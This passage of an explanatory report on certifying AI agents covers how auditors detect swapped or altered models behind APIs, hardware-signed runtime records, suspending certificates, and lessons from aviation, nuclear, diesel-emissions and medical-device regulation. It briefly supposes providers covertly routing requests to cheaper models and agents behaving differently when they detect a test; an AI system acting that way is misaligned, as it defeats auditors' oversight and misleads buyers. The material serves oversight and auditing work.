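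Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole collections of answers instead, with what statisticians call a two-sample test. In a typical test, they took about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a reference copy of a model, and as many from the endpoint. For any two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which the text matched. They then calculated:

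average match within the reference answers + average match within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To judge whether 6 could be luck, the tester can randomly shuffle all the answers into two piles many times and count how often the piles give a result of 6 or more.

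With those ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77 per cent of the time. The alterations included compressing the model to make it cheaper to run and adding a hidden watermark to its text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried the test on 31 commercial endpoints, where nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints gave detectably different answers from the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The researchers say they shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

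A different model isn't necessarily worse. On a set of programming tasks, the size of the difference was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy. A certifier should therefore treat a positive result as a reason to re-test the agent, not as a nonconformity. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a negative result doesn't certify faithful service, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

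If the AI company doesn't publish its model, the shop has no reference copy, but it can use its own answers from January instead. A difference in July would show that the model had changed, though not what had replaced it.

Newer methods make this kind of monitoring much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts that leave a model almost exactly balanced between two first words. At the lowest randomness setting, a model starts its answer to most prompts with the same word every time, but on these it sometimes uses one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually makes one of the two words disappear. To find such prompts, they send many very short ones three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. A later check needs only five of these prompts, again sent three times each.

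In laboratory tests, hourly checks of this kind would have cost about $2.20 a year. They scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best older method that also used only a model's answers scored 0.61 at the same cost. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one, the replacement of a model from the French company Mistral with a larger one.

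If endpoints kept changing at that rate, about 93 per cent would change at least once during a 12-month certificate. These were inexpensive endpoints, and a leading AI company's own service may well change less often. The method also doesn't work on every endpoint, since only 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints in a wider search had a suitable prompt.

A dishonest provider could avoid some checks by sending only a few requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method meant to catch this. The researchers run the advertised model on their own computer and score how unlikely each of the endpoint's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still look out of place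 and raises an alarm if there are more than about five to eight in 200.

When a substitute answered one request in ten, the method detected it within 200 requests at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The requests cost less than 16 cents, and the test also took a few minutes of computing. False alarms stayed below 7 per cent at all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. In one setting the method almost never detected it, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

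This method needs a copy of the advertised model, so it won't help if the shop's AI company keeps its model private. The sportswear chain that wants to buy the refund agent sees only the agent's replies. It could compare January's replies with July's, but a difference might come from a new model, new instructions or a new returns policy.

### What a hardware-signed record shows

Outsiders can get better evidence than a model's answers if the company running the model cooperates. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from their one-word answers, notes that simple comparisons of outputs fail when harmless randomness changes the text. That failure led other researchers to propose *hardware attestation*. The company runs its software in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't alter. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with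 a built-in key. Anyone who trusts the processor's maker can then check whether the fingerprint matches that of the approved version.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open standard for such records. Opaque, which sells this kind of protected computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over the standard's governance so that no single vendor controls it.

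The project's download page, PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, shows a sample record for a payments agent. The record names the model and its version and gives a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It also lists the processor, the policy in force, whether the system enforced that policy, how sensitive the data was, and where the software came from. For the agent's tools, it gives the number of calls (three) and a fingerprint of the transcript.

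A certifier would mainly compare these fields with the scope of the certificate. If the April record had a different model fingerprint from the January one, the certifier would know that the model had changed, however similar its answers were. The shop couldn't produce that fingerprint by itself because the model runs on the AI company's machines, so the AI company would have to take part.

Opaque's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* that if most organisations used TRACE, they could set limits on their agents and also "prove what they actually did". This is roughly right for tool calls that pass through the protected system, because someone with the transcript can confirm that nobody has edited it since the processor signed the record. But a valid record could describe two calls that paid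 $170 each on the same order. It would show that the approved agent ran under the approved policy, even though that policy had a gap that allowed both payments. The record also doesn't show how the agent would have treated a customer who asked differently.

The same limit applies to individual safeguards. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* proposes a signed proof that a particular safety filter ran before an agent's response. A buyer could use it to catch a vendor that advertised a filter and never switched it on, but the proof wouldn't show whether the filter recognised an attack.

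TRACE is also very new. The June version came with a warning that it might change in ways that break existing software, and by October *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cited version 0.2. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which shows interest but not how many agents produce the records. The foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that the foundation and Opaque later removed every mention of the coalition.

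### Suspending, withdrawing and restoring a certificate

When someone detects a change, the certifier must decide what happens to the certificate. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable permits for high-risk AI, lists four grounds for suspending or revoking a permit: a serious incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, and new limits from a regulator. The same list applies to both penalties, so it doesn't help a certifier choose between them.

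If a repair or a re-test could make the certificate accurate again, the certifier should do no more than suspend it. The bank-transfer tool justifies suspension on the day the certifier hears of it, because customers can already use it to get paid twice. Zhang and Xu, writing about platforms that shut out certified agents, would likewise allow a temporary suspension before a full review when the risk is immediate and severe. In disputed or fixable cases, they would give the operator notice, time to fix the problem, and an appeal.

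The model update is a less serious case, since nobody has yet seen the agent fail. The certifier could leave the certificate in force and mark the 18 results in the registry as awaiting a re-test. If the shop hasn't arranged the re-test within 30 days, the certifier could then suspend the certificate.

Withdrawal is appropriate when the certifier has no reason to wait any longer, such as when the shop has missed its deadline, permanently replaced the certified agent, or falsified its refund log. A gap in the log caused by a server failure would not be enough.

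To restore a suspended certificate, the certifier needs evidence that the reason for the suspension is gone. If the shop removes the bank-transfer tool, the certifier can check that it is gone from every server and search the bank's records for double payments. If the shop keeps the tool and builds one cap for both kinds of refund, the certifier should test the new cap as it would any other repair, and either change the requirement about cards or enforce it. The certificate should still expire on 15 January 2028, so that the shop doesn't gain time from its own mistake.

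Suspension doesn't switch the agent off, and people who rely on it may not hear about it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a company revokes an agent's authority to act for it. Under common law, the company can still be bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't been told. Whether a registry entry counts as telling them depends on legislation. A certifier should therefore send a suspension notice directly to the shop's insurer and to known buyers such as the sportswear chain, rather than expect them to check the registry daily.

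In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) designs a much more elaborate set of institutions for AI agents, with separate bodies to make rules, carry out tasks and judge the results. Even so, Ruan acknowledges that the design needs more theoretical work before it can count as legitimate, particularly on when all participants would accept its decisions. A shop is more likely to accept a suspension if the scheme's rules already state how long it can last, who hears an appeal, and what happens to customers who are halfway through a refund when it starts.

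Levy and Berger built a prototype that audits agents against a list of conditions, such as working tools and a named owner. They tested it on six scenarios they wrote themselves, and haven't measured how often it misses faults or raises false alarms. They note that their auditor is itself an AI system and can drift in the same way as the agents it checks. If a certifier's auditing tool ran on the same rented model as the refund agent, the April update would have changed both, and the certifier couldn't safely compare July's results with January's.

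## How do aviation, nuclear power, cars and medical devices make the same choices?

Regulators dealt with strict lists, unfinished audits and products that change after approval long before anyone sold an AI agent. The American rules for airliners and reactors come closest to an all-or-nothing rule, though both leave some room for judgement. The history of diesel cars and medical software is more informative about the period after approval, when the product in use may no longer behave like the one that passed.

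### Every rule, or something as safe

A new type of American airliner needs a *type certificate*, which is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of its design. Under *Issue of type certificate* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the manufacturer submits the design, test reports and calculations. The FAA must find that the aircraft meets the requirements that apply to it, so low noise cannot make up for a weak wing.

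The FAA can adapt its airworthiness rules to a particular design in several ways. If a design breaks a provision, the FAA can still approve it when other features give "an equivalent level of safety". The regulation allows no such substitution for noise, fuel venting, exhaust emissions or fuel efficiency. A manufacturer can also petition for an exemption, arguing that it would serve the public interest without harming safety. When a design has a novel feature that the existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes *special conditions*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, these are extra standards that bring the feature up to the level of safety in the existing rules.

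A standard for agents might require a staff member to approve every refund above $200. Suppose a shop instead used an agent that could not pay out more than $200, and left larger refunds to its accounts department. The shop would not meet the requirement as written, but a sensible certifier would accept the substitute.

Aircraft makers also know which rules they have to meet because, under the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, an aircraft must normally meet the requirements in force on the day its maker applied for certification. A certifier whose standard changes every quarter could adopt the same rule, so that the shoe shop doesn't face a 41st requirement after meeting the first 40.

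The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so an aeroplane could meet every numbered rule and still fail. A certifier of agents could use a similar clause when an agent poses a hazard that nobody thought of when writing the standard. For example, it could fail a refund agent that pays correctly but tells anyone who asks which parcels are on which doorsteps. Vendors would fairly object to failing a requirement they had never seen, so the certifier should publish its reason each time and propose a new requirement to cover the hazard.

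Before the FAA approves a new aeroplane, the public can learn more about the exceptions than about the ordinary tests. The FAA issues special conditions under its rulemaking procedure, normally with a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It also publishes summaries of petitions for exemption, but it does not publish a running list of the rules the aeroplane has met or failed to meet.

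After approval, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the manufacturer to report failures, malfunctions and defects. If the FAA decides that a fault probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify them. Airlines do the work, and nobody may fly an aircraft that doesn't comply.

### How the 737 MAX passed

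The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Because the aeroplane was the twelfth derivative of the 737, Boeing only had to amend an existing type certificate, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing another 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

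In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aeroplane's nose down. Boeing had added it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading.

The approvals missed this because several of them relied on the same assumption. Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unwanted MCAS command and correct it within seconds, so it rated such a fault as less than catastrophic. That rating made a single sensor acceptable, and everyone who later checked the design against the rating could honestly record a pass. But the pilots on the two flights faced several alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Business Jet Traveler reported that congressional investigators criticised these assumptions about response times.

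The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed the Boeing crashes to multiple mistakes, according to Levin (2020), *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*. JURIST also lists production pressure, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation", meaning Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, as causes. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) accused the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight".

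An audit of the refund agent could go wrong in the same way. Several of its 40 requirements might depend on staff reading every conversation the agent hands to them. The auditor could find a working handover tool, a written procedure and a named employee, and pass all three. But if that employee approves 90 handovers an hour without reading them, none of the three protects the shop. An auditor who wrote down the assumptions behind each pass would notice that all three assume the employee reads the conversations, and could test this by sending the employee a few refunds that should be refused.

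The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and let it return in November 2020. Its airworthiness directive required new software that compares the readings of two sensors. Airlines also had to test the sensor system on every aircraft and make a flight without passengers, so they checked each repaired aircraft as well as the repaired design. For an AI agent, the equivalent is checking the refund tool on every server.

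Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluating how crews behave. On 20 October 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights by Boeing, the MAX 10 became the first commercial aircraft certified under the full act (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The MAX 10 has an improved system for measuring the wing's angle to the air, and its approval triggered deadlines for the rest of the fleet. Newly certificated 737s need the improved protections from October 2027, and airlines have until October 2029 to update the MAX aircraft they already fly.

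For three years, passengers may board a MAX that lacks protections the newest version has. The FAA evidently considers the older aircraft safe enough in the meantime, and airlines can't modify a whole fleet at once. A certifier that adds a requirement for agents must also decide whether and when already certified agents have to meet it. Setting a deadline for each new requirement would be clearer than exempting older certificates until they expire, and the deadline for a software change could be weeks instead of years.

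### 398 items before a reactor gets its fuel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes something much closer to a partial audit status than the registries of cloud services and cryptographic modules do. It can give a company a *combined licence* to build and later operate a reactor. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with acceptance criteria. The eCFR's *Operation under a combined license* bars the company from loading nuclear fuel or operating the reactor until the NRC finds that the reactor meets those criteria.

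Vogtle Unit 3, in Georgia, was the first reactor to get through this process. Its licence originally had 875 items, 819 from the standard reactor design and 56 specific to the site. By July 2022 there were 398, according to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document* (2022). The NRC had approved a series of licence amendments that merged items, removed duplicates and changed the content of others.

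Because more than half the items were deleted, it looks as if the strict rule led to weaker requirements, but readers can check whether it did. The final 98-page public list, which opens with the NRC's *Key for Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC) Status Report*, still has a line for every deleted item, with the number of the amendment that removed it. Of the first 45 items, 21 are deletions. A registry for agents should also keep its deleted requirements. If the refund limit vanished from the shoe shop's entry, readers would see "39 of 39 passed" and not know that a requirement had been removed.

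For each remaining item, the list links to the company's notice that it had finished the work, the NRC's review of that notice, and any inspection reports. One item has 18 reports on construction. The list also records small errors, such as a notice that left out a word. Its weakest feature is the label "Sufficient Information", which means the company has adequately described how it *will* complete an unfinished item. A hurried reader could easily mistake that for a pass. The label "Not finished: plan accepted" would be harder to misread.

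The public can also intervene. At least 180 days before the planned fuel loading, the NRC publishes a notice, and anyone whose interests the plant may affect has 60 days to ask for a hearing. They must show at the outset that the plant does not or will not meet one of the criteria, and that this would matter for safety. The NRC may still allow the reactor to operate during a hearing if it finds that the public would be adequately protected. No registry discussed for agents gives outsiders a comparable right, even though the sportswear chain might well know something about the refund agent that the certifier doesn't.

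#### What "all criteria met" rested on

NRC staff reviewed all of the company's completion notices and rejected those with too little information. But they checked only whether each notice gave a sufficient basis for the company's claim. Inspectors were responsible for checking whether the claims were true, and they targeted about 37 per cent of the items, or roughly 147 of the 398.

If six of the 398 items had been unmet, inspectors who picked 147 at random would have missed all six about 6 per cent of the time. The NRC instead ranked items by how much assurance an inspection would give, so that inspectors spent their time where they were most likely to find a serious flaw. It also inspected the company's system for finding and correcting its own mistakes. An all-or-nothing rule therefore does not require the certifier to test everything in equal depth.

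Inspectors made 121 findings at Unit 3. They tied 64 of these to particular items on the list, and all 64 were green, the lowest of the NRC's four colour grades. Two other findings were white, the next grade up, and both concerned electrical cables.

Builders have to keep safety-related cables separate from other cables, so that one fault can't disable both. Inside certain cabinets at the Vogtle nuclear plant, the required gap was one inch. The NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021) describes how the company's staff wrote 57 internal reports about cable separation in November and December 2020, and how the company ordered work to stop in March 2021. In 26 cases, the company's own quality inspectors had checked the finished installation and missed the problem. The company blamed a culture in which workers did not follow standards and managers did not consistently correct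 them.

The NRC saw no immediate danger, because there was no fuel in the reactor and the company had to fix the faults before loading any. It closed the two findings only after a further inspection in March 2022. The inspectors checked whether the company understood the cause, had looked for the same fault elsewhere, and had done enough to prevent it from recurring. The shoe shop's certifier could check the same things for split refunds. For example, if the refund tool checked each payment separately, a tool that issues gift vouchers may do so too.

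A closed item could also reopen. If new information undermined the basis for a pass, the company had to tell the NRC and show that the plant still met the criterion. Ordinary repairs triggered this duty only if they crossed one of five thresholds, such as an engineering change that materially affected the result, or a repair that needed a very different kind of test from the original. Under industry guidance, the company was expected to warn the NRC within seven days, or within 24 hours once it had declared the whole list complete. Three items at Unit 3 required such notices. The NRC could also withdraw its own decision on a closed item, according to an earlier NRC notice. These rules handle changes during an audit more precisely than voiding every earlier pass or keeping them all.

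The company declared the list complete on 29 July 2022, and the NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022) dates the official finding to 3 August. The finding took only five days because staff had been reviewing notices for years. The NRC (2022) then moved the reactor into its programme for operating plants and kept inspectors on site.

From that point, the items on the construction list are no longer requirements, except those with a hearing still open. This works for checks such as whether the builders left an inch between two cables, because other rules govern later changes to the plant. The refund limit would have to remain a requirement, because the agent must keep to it on every order for as long as it runs.

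The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is giving companies more ways to meet its reactor requirements, but they must still meet all of them. In July 2026, it proposed a large revision that would allow more alternatives to fixed requirements, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, criticised "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). Another rule lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, though the NRC still evaluates the safety of the commercial project itself (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026). The new framework for advanced reactors still bans operating a reactor under a combined licence until the NRC finds that it meets the acceptance criteria (eCFR).

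### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

American rules set a separate limit for each pollutant in a car's exhaust. A manufacturer can choose among several sets of limits for a model, as long as its fleet meets an average for nitrogen oxides (NOx), but the model must then meet every limit in its set. In 2014, the separate limits prevented two diesel cars' good results for other pollutants from masking their excessive NOx. On the road, the cars' carbon monoxide was well within the limit and their hydrocarbons nearly always were, but their NOx was many times the limit.

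The measurements come from Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned the study. The researchers fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them in ordinary traffic on motorways, in cities and up and down a mountain road in California. A state laboratory also ran two of the cars through the official test on rollers. The report identifies the cars only by letters, but Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, named them in a later presentation.

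| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not part of this test | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. Cold starts, which normally raise emissions, could not explain the gap, because the official test includes one and the road tests began with the engine already warm.

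In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the laboratory test, from signs such as steering wheel position, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. Volkswagen admitted doing so. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that the agency credited a West Virginia University study with raising the question.

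The BMW's result on the mountain road points to a different problem. A car can exceed a limit on steep hills simply because the official test doesn't include any. Likewise, an agent may fail in a kind of conversation that the certifier never tried, even if it can't detect when it is being tested.

Road tests also have to cover varied conditions. The researchers drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and on average it emitted six times the limit. But it was below the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 kilometres an hour, so it would have passed a road test confined to those stretches. Thompson and colleagues also warned against generalising from three cars, although three were enough to show that a laboratory pass could be badly misleading.

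The study was cheap, funded by an award that Thiruvengadam puts at about $69,000. The university could do the work because anyone can get a car, drive it and measure its exhaust without Volkswagen's consent or software. Outsiders testing a refund agent can likewise see what it says and what it pays them, but they can't so easily see whether it has leaked data to somebody else.

#### Europe moves the test onto the road

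European officials already suspected that laboratory tests made diesel cars look cleaner than they were on the road. ICCT (2014) collected road measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, and most of the European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was preparing road tests for new models. These tests became part of approval in 2017. At first, a new model could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, which gave car makers time to redesign their engines.

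A later ICCT analysis of diesel cars built before the road tests began found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77 to 100 per cent of the tests and vehicle averages it examined. The ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and exceeding it suggests illegal software but does not prove it. Even so, the results suggest that the problem went beyond Volkswagen and that the system itself was flawed.

Manufacturers could still specially prepare a car for road tests before approval, so the EU added checks on cars already in use. Each year, approval authorities must test cars in use from some of the models they approved, and accredited outside laboratories can run tests as well. Since September 2020, each member state has also had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registered the year before, so a country with two million new registrations must make at least 50 checks. The European Commission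 can test cars itself, order an EU-wide recall and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

These rules let several bodies re-test. This matters because a national authority may be reluctant to find fault with a model it approved, or with a large local employer. Under AIUC-1, by contrast, the company that issued the certificate also runs the quarterly tests. A scheme for agents could let an insurer or a second certifier trigger a re-test without the first certifier's agreement.

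In both systems, outsiders see very little of a car's test results before approval. They generally get the official figures once the model is on sale.

In *On-Road NOx Emissions Evaluation of the Repair Effectiveness for Recalled Volkswagen Group*, Bishop measured recalled cars on the road and found that they emitted 83 per cent less NOx per unit of fuel than cars before the repair. Among fully repaired cars the reduction was 91 per cent. It is therefore important to test the cars actually in use, because testing only a perfectly repaired car would have given the higher figure. Bishop calls the repairs a success because the cars now emitted about as much as diesel trucks on the same roads, or slightly less. That standard is looser than the original limit. A car that had emitted 20 times the limit would still emit more than three times the limit after an 83 per cent cut.

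### Approving a medical device's changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed how to approve software that its maker intends to keep improving, a problem the other regulators mostly avoid. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application for a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without a new application.

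FDA guidance for devices that use AI divides the plan for changing a device into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, including the results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the testing controls the risks. A change that isn't in the plan, or that the manufacturer can't make as the plan prescribes, is subject to the usual rules, which may require a new application.

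Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it as more hospitals send images. Its plan might reserve 1,000 scans that the developers never see. The company could then release a new version only if, for each make of scanner, the new version caught at least as many strokes on those scans as the approved version, with no more false alarms. If it did better overall but worse on one make, the company couldn't release it under the plan. Looking for tumours would be a new purpose, so the company would need to go back to the FDA.

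The plan should compare each new version with the one the FDA approved, because small losses can add up over successive updates. If each version were allowed to catch up to one percentage point fewer strokes than the version before it, software that once caught 95 per cent of strokes might catch only 85 per cent after ten updates, even though every update had passed.

A plan that let the shoe shop adopt new models after repeating the 18 conversation tests would need the same safeguard. Each new model would have to be compared with the one the certifier originally tested.

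The FDA also treats strict rules differently from the FAA. The maker of a high-risk device must give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, and the FDA weighs the device's probable benefits against its probable risks. Most moderate-risk devices instead reach the market on evidence that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Manufacturers still have fixed duties, such as those on labelling and quality control, but the FDA can allow a device that carries a serious risk if patients stand to gain enough from it.

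Weighing benefits against risks works in medicine partly because the same patient usually gets the benefit and bears the risk. With the refund agent, one customer gets a quick refund and another may have their address leaked. That trade-off is much harder to justify, so the FDA's example is a poor argument for averaging across an agent's requirements.

While a medical device application is pending, the FDA generally won't confirm that it exists unless the manufacturer has already announced it. The FDA publishes a summary after its decision. The manufacturer then tests each planned change itself, and must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA inspects manufacturers and can order a recall, but no outside laboratory has to repeat the tests before a planned update reaches patients. A certifier of agents could provide that independent check by keeping the reserved tests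 to itself and running them whenever the vendor wants to make a change.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

The designs of aircraft and reactors stay fixed until someone with authority approves a change, though they can still change many times. By July 2022, Vogtle Unit 3 was on its 188th licence amendment, about one every three weeks since the NRC issued the licence in 2012. The NRC knew about every amendment beforehand, whereas the certifier of the shoe shop's AI agent may first learn of a new model from a customer's complaint.

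Engineers can also use physics to generalize from a test. A wing that holds at one and a half times the greatest load it should ever meet will hold at smaller loads, so one test covers a range of cases. Testing an agent on one wording of a request doesn't guarantee how it will respond to another, and there are many ways to ask for a split refund. Certifiers come closest to being able to generalize as engineers do when ordinary software enforces a limit.

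Boeing misjudged how people would respond to a piece of software, and Volkswagen's software behaved differently when it detected a test. Neither failure, however, had much to do with physics. Checking how software behaves and how people respond to it is the part of aviation and car regulation that most resembles certifying agents, and it is where a formal pass proved least reliable. Agent certifiers should keep this in mind when they borrow methods from older industries.

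Aviation also has decades of accident investigations to draw on, and many of its rules exist because of a particular crash. Agents have been in wide use for only a few years, and a shop whose agent overpays refunds has no general duty to report it. A certification scheme could make such reports a condition of the certificate. Evidence would build up quickly, because errors accumulate much faster in an agent that handles thousands of conversations a month than in an airliner. Someone would still have to act on the reports, as the months between the two MAX crashes show.

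The largest difference is legal power. The FAA can ground an aeroplane, the NRC can keep fuel out of a reactor, and the FDA can order a recall. A private certifier can only withdraw its certificate, and the shoe shop could then keep running the agent that splits refunds. The certifier's influence comes from buyers and insurers who insist on a certificate, so it is weakest over vendors whose customers never ask for one.

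The refund agent also differs in timing, because it was already issuing refunds to customers when its audit began. Vogtle's cable faults endangered nobody at the time because the reactor had no fuel, and airlines could not carry passengers on the MAX 10 until the FAA approved it. When an agent already in use fails a requirement during its audit, customers are already exposed to the problem, which is a reason to publish the failure sooner than the FAA or the FDA would.

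In other respects, certifiers of agents have an easier job. They can copy an agent and hold 2,000 test conversations overnight, about twice the number of test flights Boeing made with the MAX 10, at a tiny fraction of the cost. A shop can repair its agent for every customer on the same afternoon, while airlines have until 2029 to finish updating the MAX. Older industries test heavily before approval and more lightly afterwards, partly because each test is expensive. Agents change faster and cost less to test, so their certifiers have good reason to do much more of their work after issuing the certificate.

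| Field | Must the product meet every requirement? | What can the public see before approval? | Who checks it after approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners | Yes, but the FAA can accept equivalent safety or grant an exemption, and it adds conditions for novel features | Proposed exceptions and special conditions, but no list of passes and failures | Manufacturers report defects; airlines inspect and repair under FAA directives |
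| US reactors under a combined licence | Yes, before fuel loading, though amendments can change the list | The status of each item, with reviews and inspection reports, and a chance to request a hearing | The operator, with NRC inspectors on site |
| Diesel cars | Yes, for each pollutant, with a fleet average for NOx in the US | Very little; official results generally come out once the car is on sale | In the EU, national authorities, accredited laboratories and the European Commission |
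| US medical devices | Fixed duties apply, but the FDA weighs benefits against risks or compares the device with one already on sale | Almost nothing, unless the manufacturer announces its application | The manufacturer tests planned changes and reports harm; the FDA inspects and can order recalls |
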